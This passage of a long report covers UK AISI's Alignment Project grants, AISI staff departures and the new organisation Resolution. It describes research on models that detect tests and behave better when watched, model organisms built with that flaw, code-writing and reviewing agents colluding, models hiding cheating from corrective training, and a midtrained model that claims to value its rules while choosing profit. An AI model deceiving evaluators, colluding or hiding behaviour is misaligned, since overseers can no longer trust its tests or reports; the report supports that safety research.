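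Marklund and colleagues acknowledge a grant from AISI but do not name the Alignment Project. Their subject is so close to that of Van Roy's funded project that the money very probably came from the Alignment Project. The paper supplies a definition that Van Roy's project needs, but does not yet show which kinds of training lead to catastrophe.

### What people's choices reveal

Van Roy works with Ramesh Johari on a second grant, *(Mis)aligned Preferences*, which John Duchi leads. Stanford MS&E says the project is about what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

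The usual data are raters' choices between two answers. Suppose 60% of raters choose a blunt answer over a gentle one. Everyone may be nearly indifferent and pick the blunt answer 60% of the time, or 60% of people may always prefer bluntness and the other 40% always prefer gentleness. One choice per person cannot distinguish these cases, however many people take part. In the first case the best system might use either style with anyone, but in the second it should find out which style each person prefers.

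Asking each person twice would show whether the raters are nearly indifferent or have fixed tastes. Nearly indifferent raters would repeat their answer only 52% of the time, while raters with fixed tastes would always repeat it. In this example, asking the same people again is more useful than asking any number of new people once.

Choices can also misrepresent what people prefer. People click on headlines they would not defend, and a rater who knows that her answers will train a model may exaggerate to pull it towards her own view. A model trained on such choices would fit the data without reflecting users' actual preferences.

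### Models that know they are being tested

AI models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested, as people often do when they are watched. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen has a two-year grant to study how models detect tests and what researchers can do about it. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping lead the project.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model suspects 96% of tests, and misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it suspects a test, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of tests and underestimate its rate by a factor of 25.

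Models' suspicion that they are being tested has already made some tests unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on an advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

But a model can often suspect a test without being able to tell tests from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models could distinguish AISI's simulated coding tasks from records of its staff's real work with an AI coding tool. All of them did little better than chance. A model that called everything a test would also score 50% on an even mixture, even though it would suspect every test. Such a model might be safe in practice, since it would behave during real work as if it were being watched. The danger is a model that can recognise real work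 and behaves worse when it does. Testers therefore need to measure how often a model suspects a test, how often it is right, and whether its behaviour changes.

The ELLIS team's planned tools include benchmarks, probes for test awareness and recipes for "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study. These model organisms would behave well whenever they detected a test. Because the researchers built the flaw in, they could check whether their methods found it.

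The team also plans to publish code for steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. If researchers find a pattern that appears when the model suspects a test, they can try to suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues in which a similar method reduced test-aware behaviour. The results can be hard to interpret. If a model behaves worse after steering, it may have stopped suspecting a test, or suppressing the pattern may have damaged its other abilities.

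Before the grant, Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem wrote *The Hawthorne effect in reasoning models*, a study of how to measure and steer test awareness. The title refers to people's tendency to change their behaviour when observed. Other groups are working on similar tools. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for test awareness that cites her paper, came out of LASR, a separate research programme that funded it. The ELLIS team will need to offer more than another benchmark, and its planned model organisms and steering methods look more distinctive.

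### The four Canadian projects

The Canadian teams have small grants and narrow research questions. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta wants to measure failures that are too rare for ordinary testing to find. According to Brooks, Jiang plans to use statistical tools that are standard for studying rare events but that AI researchers have neglected.

One such tool divides a rare event into more common stages. If one conversation in 100 turns to a dangerous subject, one in 100 of those gets past the model's first refusal, and one in 1,000 of those ends in usable instructions, the overall rate is one in 10 million. A few thousand tests at each stage could give a reasonable estimate, while testing whole conversations would take tens of millions. This works when failures build up gradually, but not for a hidden backdoor that can take a model from normal behaviour to failure in a single step,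 because there are no stages to measure. If the method works for other failures, regulators could use it to compare two models whose failures are too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying whether developers can correct a model's bad behaviour by training it further while people are using it. Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute to which Kong and Jiang belong, says this behaviour could include learning to cheat at tasks or drifting from the model's purpose without the user noticing.

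A central question in Kong's project is how much data corrective training needs. If a model cheats on one task in 1,000, reviewers have to inspect about 100,000 outputs to collect 100 examples of cheating. A method that needed only ten examples would reduce that to about 10,000 outputs. Some behaviours may resist correction, and training could teach a model to hide them. Kong's stated aims include finding out whether corrective training can be trusted or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards, so a finding that it can't be trusted would also be useful.

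Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to seek provable guarantees for groups of AI agents that work together. Checking each agent separately may not be enough. For example, if a firm uses one agent to write code and another to review it, and rewards both for finishing quickly, both could gain if the reviewer approves everything. Rewarding the reviewer for each genuine fault it finds would give it an incentive to check the code. A guarantee would be a proof that no agent, or pair of agents, could do better by breaking the rules, though the proof would still depend on knowing the agents' goals.

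Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at Toronto, has the project furthest from any AI product: he proposes to train models on simulated particle physics data. Nobody knows exactly what process produced the text on the internet, so it is hard to tell whether a language model has learned that process or only surface patterns in the text. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the underlying quantities, such as a particle's mass, and can check whether the model has recovered them. Kahn also wants to study scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with its size and the amount of training data. The results would help alignment only if models learn from language in roughly the same way as from particle collisions.

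### Training a model's motives

The clearest published result so far concerns alignment midtraining. Developers train a model on many documents about how an AI system should behave, after its initial training on general text and before its later training on examples of good answers. They hope the model will learn the principles and apply them in situations the later examples do not cover. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, carried out at the non-profit Arcadia Impact. They name the Alignment Project among their funders.

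They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher chooses one of five ships for a trading voyage. A dispatcher can follow a charter with seven rules or pick whatever makes the most money. The experiment had three main steps:

1. Train one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.
2. Train both on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit point to the same ship, so that the examples do not reveal which motive is right.
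3. Test them on cases in which the two motives point to different ships.

This is the problem of the two invoice-paying agents. In the largest model tested, GLM-4.5-Air, midtraining determined the outcome. The version midtrained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while the other version chose profit 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite being trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. The profit model's rate fell from 92% to 46%. The charter model also became more sensitive to price, abandoning the rules more often as the cost of obeying them rose.

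This is slightly less alarming than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives. Every example that could distinguish the motives therefore favoured the new one, and a model that learns from evidence should move in that direction. Still, both motives also weakened when 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. Real training data contain mistakes and conflicting examples, so a company cannot count on every informative example favouring the intended motive.

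The charter model that had switched to profit still knew the rules, and it claimed to prefer them to profit about as often as the model that obeyed them. Developers who judged the method by asking models about their values would have concluded that it had worked.

A second experiment tested whether models would follow rules that were covered in the midtraining documents but not in the later examples, which demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of those two rules from the midtraining documents and left only descriptions. This is a serious limitation, because developers most need the method for situations that they cannot demonstrate.

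The effect also depended on the type of later training. In another model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by ordinary training on examples, but by only 8 points when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the profitable ship.

Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining helps when later training demonstrates everything the developer wants, but does not make up for gaps or errors in that training. Their fictional world kept the model's earlier knowledge from confusing the results, but choosing ships is far simpler than the decisions a company's AI agent has to make. They also shortened the later training, using about a tenth of the tokens in the full public recipe and leaving out training on human feedback. AI companies may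 have better unpublished methods, and the researchers ask them to disclose more about how they use midtraining.

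## March to December 2026: what became of the second round

When the UK government announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, it promised a second round in the summer. The AI Security Institute also wrote that applications for the next round "will open this summer". In mid-March it was slightly more cautious, writing on the fund's website that it "expected" applications to reopen in summer 2026.

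By 13 August the AI Security Institute had changed the notice on the website. It now thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but expected to run "further academic grant programs". It gave no reason. This leaves open a second round in 2027 or a different kind of scheme.

The notice sent readers to AISI's grants page for news. At the end of May 2026, that page still described the two older schemes, the Challenge Fund and the Systemic AI Safety Grants, and advertised a webinar for applicants on Thursday 12 June 2025. The page is therefore a poor guide to AISI's plans. The Challenge Fund would be a weak substitute for a second round, since its maximum grant of £200,000 is less than half the Alignment Project's average.

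AISI itself has received more money since the August notice. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the extra £120 million pays for testing, research and technical standards. The research could include grants to outsiders, but the Treasury's description does not mention any. On 30 November the prime minister called for an international agreement whose first principle is that "AI does what we want, and we can tell when it is going wrong". This principle is close to the fund's own two questions. But the tasks he gave AISI were to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting and to help companies with independent tests of their models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

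### Departures from AISI's alignment team

Between March and August, AISI also lost several of the people who had created the fund. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit. He called AISI his favourite job to date. He had left by 29 June, when he spoke of AISI in the past tense in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Reed, 2026).

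The non-profit is Resolution, which Irving and six co-founders launched in June. Two of the six, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, also came from AISI's alignment team. Pfau co-wrote the debate safety case, and Holness-Tofts had led the Alignment Project's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The other four came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. More of AISI's alignment researchers were due to join. The organisation was first called Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend's startup already had that name.

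The departures and the change of plan happened within the same five months, but this does not show that one caused the other. AISI did not mention the departures in its notice, and Resolution did not mention a second round in its launch post.

It is also unclear how the departures affected the 60 funded teams. The monthly calls with Research Sponsors alone would mean about 60 calls a month for AISI's staff. In August AISI was still offering grantees support from its alignment team throughout their projects. The team still existed in October, when AISI advertised a vacancy in it for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents. AISI has not published a list of Sponsors, so outsiders cannot tell which grantees, if any, had to change theirs.

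Irving still thinks highly of government work. He told Reed that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or non-profits, because the companies already have so many. When Reed asked what AISI should do in the next few years, Irving named testing for dangerous capabilities, working on safeguards and advising policymakers, but did not mention grants.

### Resolution's $160 million

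In July, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* showed that the new organisation had far more money than the fund its founders had left. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant is about 13 times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in the year before the Alignment Project opened.

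Of the $160 million, $108 million is unconditional. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. Even the conditional part is larger than the Alignment Project's first round of £27 million (about $36 million).

| | Alignment Project, first round | Resolution's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About $36 million | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions |
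| Source | AISI and 15 partners | Coefficient Giving alone |
| Recipients | About 60 teams in eight countries | One organisation, which hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years |
| Time to a decision | 14 to 16 weeks from launch, as planned | Six weeks from the first conversation |
| Who chooses the research | Applicants propose it and reviewers select | Research directors who report to Irving |

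The average Alignment Project grant is about $600,000, which has to cover a whole team for the length of its project. Resolution has not announced how long its money has to last, but if 60 people spent the $108 million over three years, each would spend $600,000 a year. Much of this would go on computing power, and Resolution pays well above the usual rates for academics and non-profits.

The speed comparison is less fair to AISI than it looks, because Coefficient Giving had to judge one proposal from well-known researchers, while AISI had to sort through more than 800, many from people new to the field. Finding unknown researchers takes longer than funding people the funder already trusts.

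Resolution's $108 million includes a "small regranting budget" for outside alignment research and for services that the whole field shares. Resolution did not publish the amount. If the budget were 5% of that total, it would pay for nine grants of the Alignment Project's average size, so Resolution is unlikely to replace the missing round.

### Many small teams or one large one

Resolution plans to work on many of the subjects in the Alignment Project's agenda, including debate, learning theory, game theory and the estimation of rare failures. It differs mainly in how it organises the work. AISI divided the problem into questions that people could answer separately, whereas Resolution wants people working on different questions to be in the same organisation, many of them in one building in Berkeley.

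It argues that a partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. For example, learning theory could show whether practical training reaches the equilibria that proofs about debate assume. Timaeus specialises in singular learning theory, the branch of mathematics behind the local learning coefficient. Resolution expects this theory to show when in training a developer can best influence a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be, which scalable oversight could supply. If separate groups exchanged ideas every six months and superintelligence arrived in three years, they would have only six chances to combine such results.

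A large organisation can also spread its fixed costs. AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with researchers who cannot keep them secure, and strong security is expensive. Sixty teams would each have to pay for it, whereas Resolution can protect all its research areas together. Those areas can also share the engineers who build tools for automated research.

The main advantage of separate teams is the insurance that OpenAI described when it joined the fund. Suppose a funder backs ten ideas, each with a 10% chance of success. If the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the assumption is right, each idea has a 20% chance of success, and if it is wrong, none can succeed. Each idea still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls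 to 45%.

Resolution recognises this danger. It says safety research inside AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets" and admits that the same could happen at Resolution. It plans to give its research directors a lot of freedom over what they study and whom they hire, but they will all work for Irving, and a single donor will fund everything at first. The Alignment Project was not fully independent of Irving's views either, since his team wrote much of the agenda and screened the first applications. Still, researchers it funds, such as a statistician in Alberta, can believe that debate is a dead end without having to persuade a director.

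The two also attract different people. A professor can take an Alignment Project grant without giving up a university post or moving to California. Resolution mostly wants experienced researchers who will join full-time, and it does not plan to hire people who still need much mentoring. It concedes that competing for senior staff may reduce opportunities for younger ones, and has asked how the field could create "postdoc-like positions" for them. A second round of the Alignment Project could have paid for such jobs.

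Resolution sees the shortage of experienced people who could found new teams as one of the main limits on how much money the field can use. Coefficient Giving seems to share this concern, because it made part of the grant conditional on hiring. AISI, however, did not fund 41 shortlisted proposals, most of them from applicants who already had an employer. Small projects at universities may therefore lack money even while large donors struggle to find enough organisations to support.

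### The bet on theory and automation

Irving wants theory because he does not trust good behaviour to carry over from one setting to another. He gave Reed an example from about 2022, when he worked on a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow. The researchers had trained Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they then taught it to write poetry, it still answered questions politely but was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism". They could see that problem and fix it, but Irving worries about the point at which models become more capable than the people who supervise them, because all the existing evidence comes from before that point. He and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when Amodei expected good behaviour to carry over as models grew.

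Resolution therefore wants reasons to trust a training method before anyone uses it on a superintelligent system. It does not expect to prove that any real neural network is safe. Like AISI's alignment team, it hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees and then bring actual training as close as it can to the assumptions behind those guarantees. It would also count a proof that some method cannot work as a useful result, and one reason it stays outside the AI companies is that it could publicise such a result more loudly.

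Theoretical research has usually been slow, and Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. Resolution hopes to speed up the research by having AI systems do much of it. When it launched, it noted that coding agents had recently become good enough to run experiments and that AI models had begun to settle open problems in mathematics, such as the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which turned out to be false. In theoretical work, AI systems can suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical checks and verify proofs.

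Automated research also produces many plausible but wrong results, and Resolution thinks theory will help to filter them out. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones pass an experiment. That leaves 108 ideas, nine of them good. If those 108 then go through a theoretical check with the same accuracy, about eight good ideas and ten bad ones remain, so the share of good ideas rises from 8% to 45%. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If an experiment and a proof both started from the same poor definition of honesty, the same bad ideas would pass both.

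Resolution thinks AI is worst at choosing the definition. It argues that good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models lack the judgement people gain from years of experience and mentoring. It plans to have senior researchers direct the AI systems, and to record their decisions so that models can learn from them. Even so, it is "not confident that automation will work in time", and cites *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, on the mistakes that reviewers would find hardest to catch.

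A group working on agent foundations, the study of basic concepts such as agency and trust, joined Resolution partly to see whether AI could speed up its research. The announcement, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, expresses uncertainty about how much AI will help. Its author also thinks most safety research, including the team's own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and considers it more important to delay or stop the race to build it.

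### How well AI does alignment research

Two studies from August 2026 support both the hopes and the doubts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could measure all of these failures, so they could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again.

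*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which research is worth doing by having them choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50% on average, and with only 92 pairs a guesser's score would typically vary by about five percentage points, so 60% is weak evidence of any judgement. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, the newer models scored close to chance or below it, so there was no clear sign that models' judgement of research had improved along with their ability to carry it out.

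A 17-point difference in accuracy matters more when each choice depends on the one before. Suppose a research manager picks one of eight proposals through a three-round knockout of paired comparisons. With 77% accuracy in each comparison, the best proposal wins 46% of the time. With 60% accuracy, it wins only 22% of the time, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. The human figure also supports spreading money across many projects, because even experienced people would miss the best proposal more than half the time.

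These results make some grants look less valuable to a funder. AI agents may now work faster than a researcher paid for a year to improve a known score. Work that decides what to measure is harder to replace, such as Van Roy's attempt to define a catastrophe or the ELLIS Institute's plan to build models with known flaws. Resolution similarly expects new ideas to become more valuable as AI takes over routine research, so it worries about losing younger researchers with ideas of their own. Future grants could reasonably include less for salaries and more for access to AI models, which the Alignment Project already offers as credits.

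Timing is a harder problem for a grant scheme. AISI took almost seven months from opening the first round to announcing its results, and it recommended projects of up to two years. If a second round opened in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, its longest projects would end in about August 2029. Superintelligence could already exist by then, on Irving's estimate of two to three years from June 2026. He also accepts that it could take 10 to 20 years, which would leave plenty of time for a two-year grant to a mathematician to be useful.
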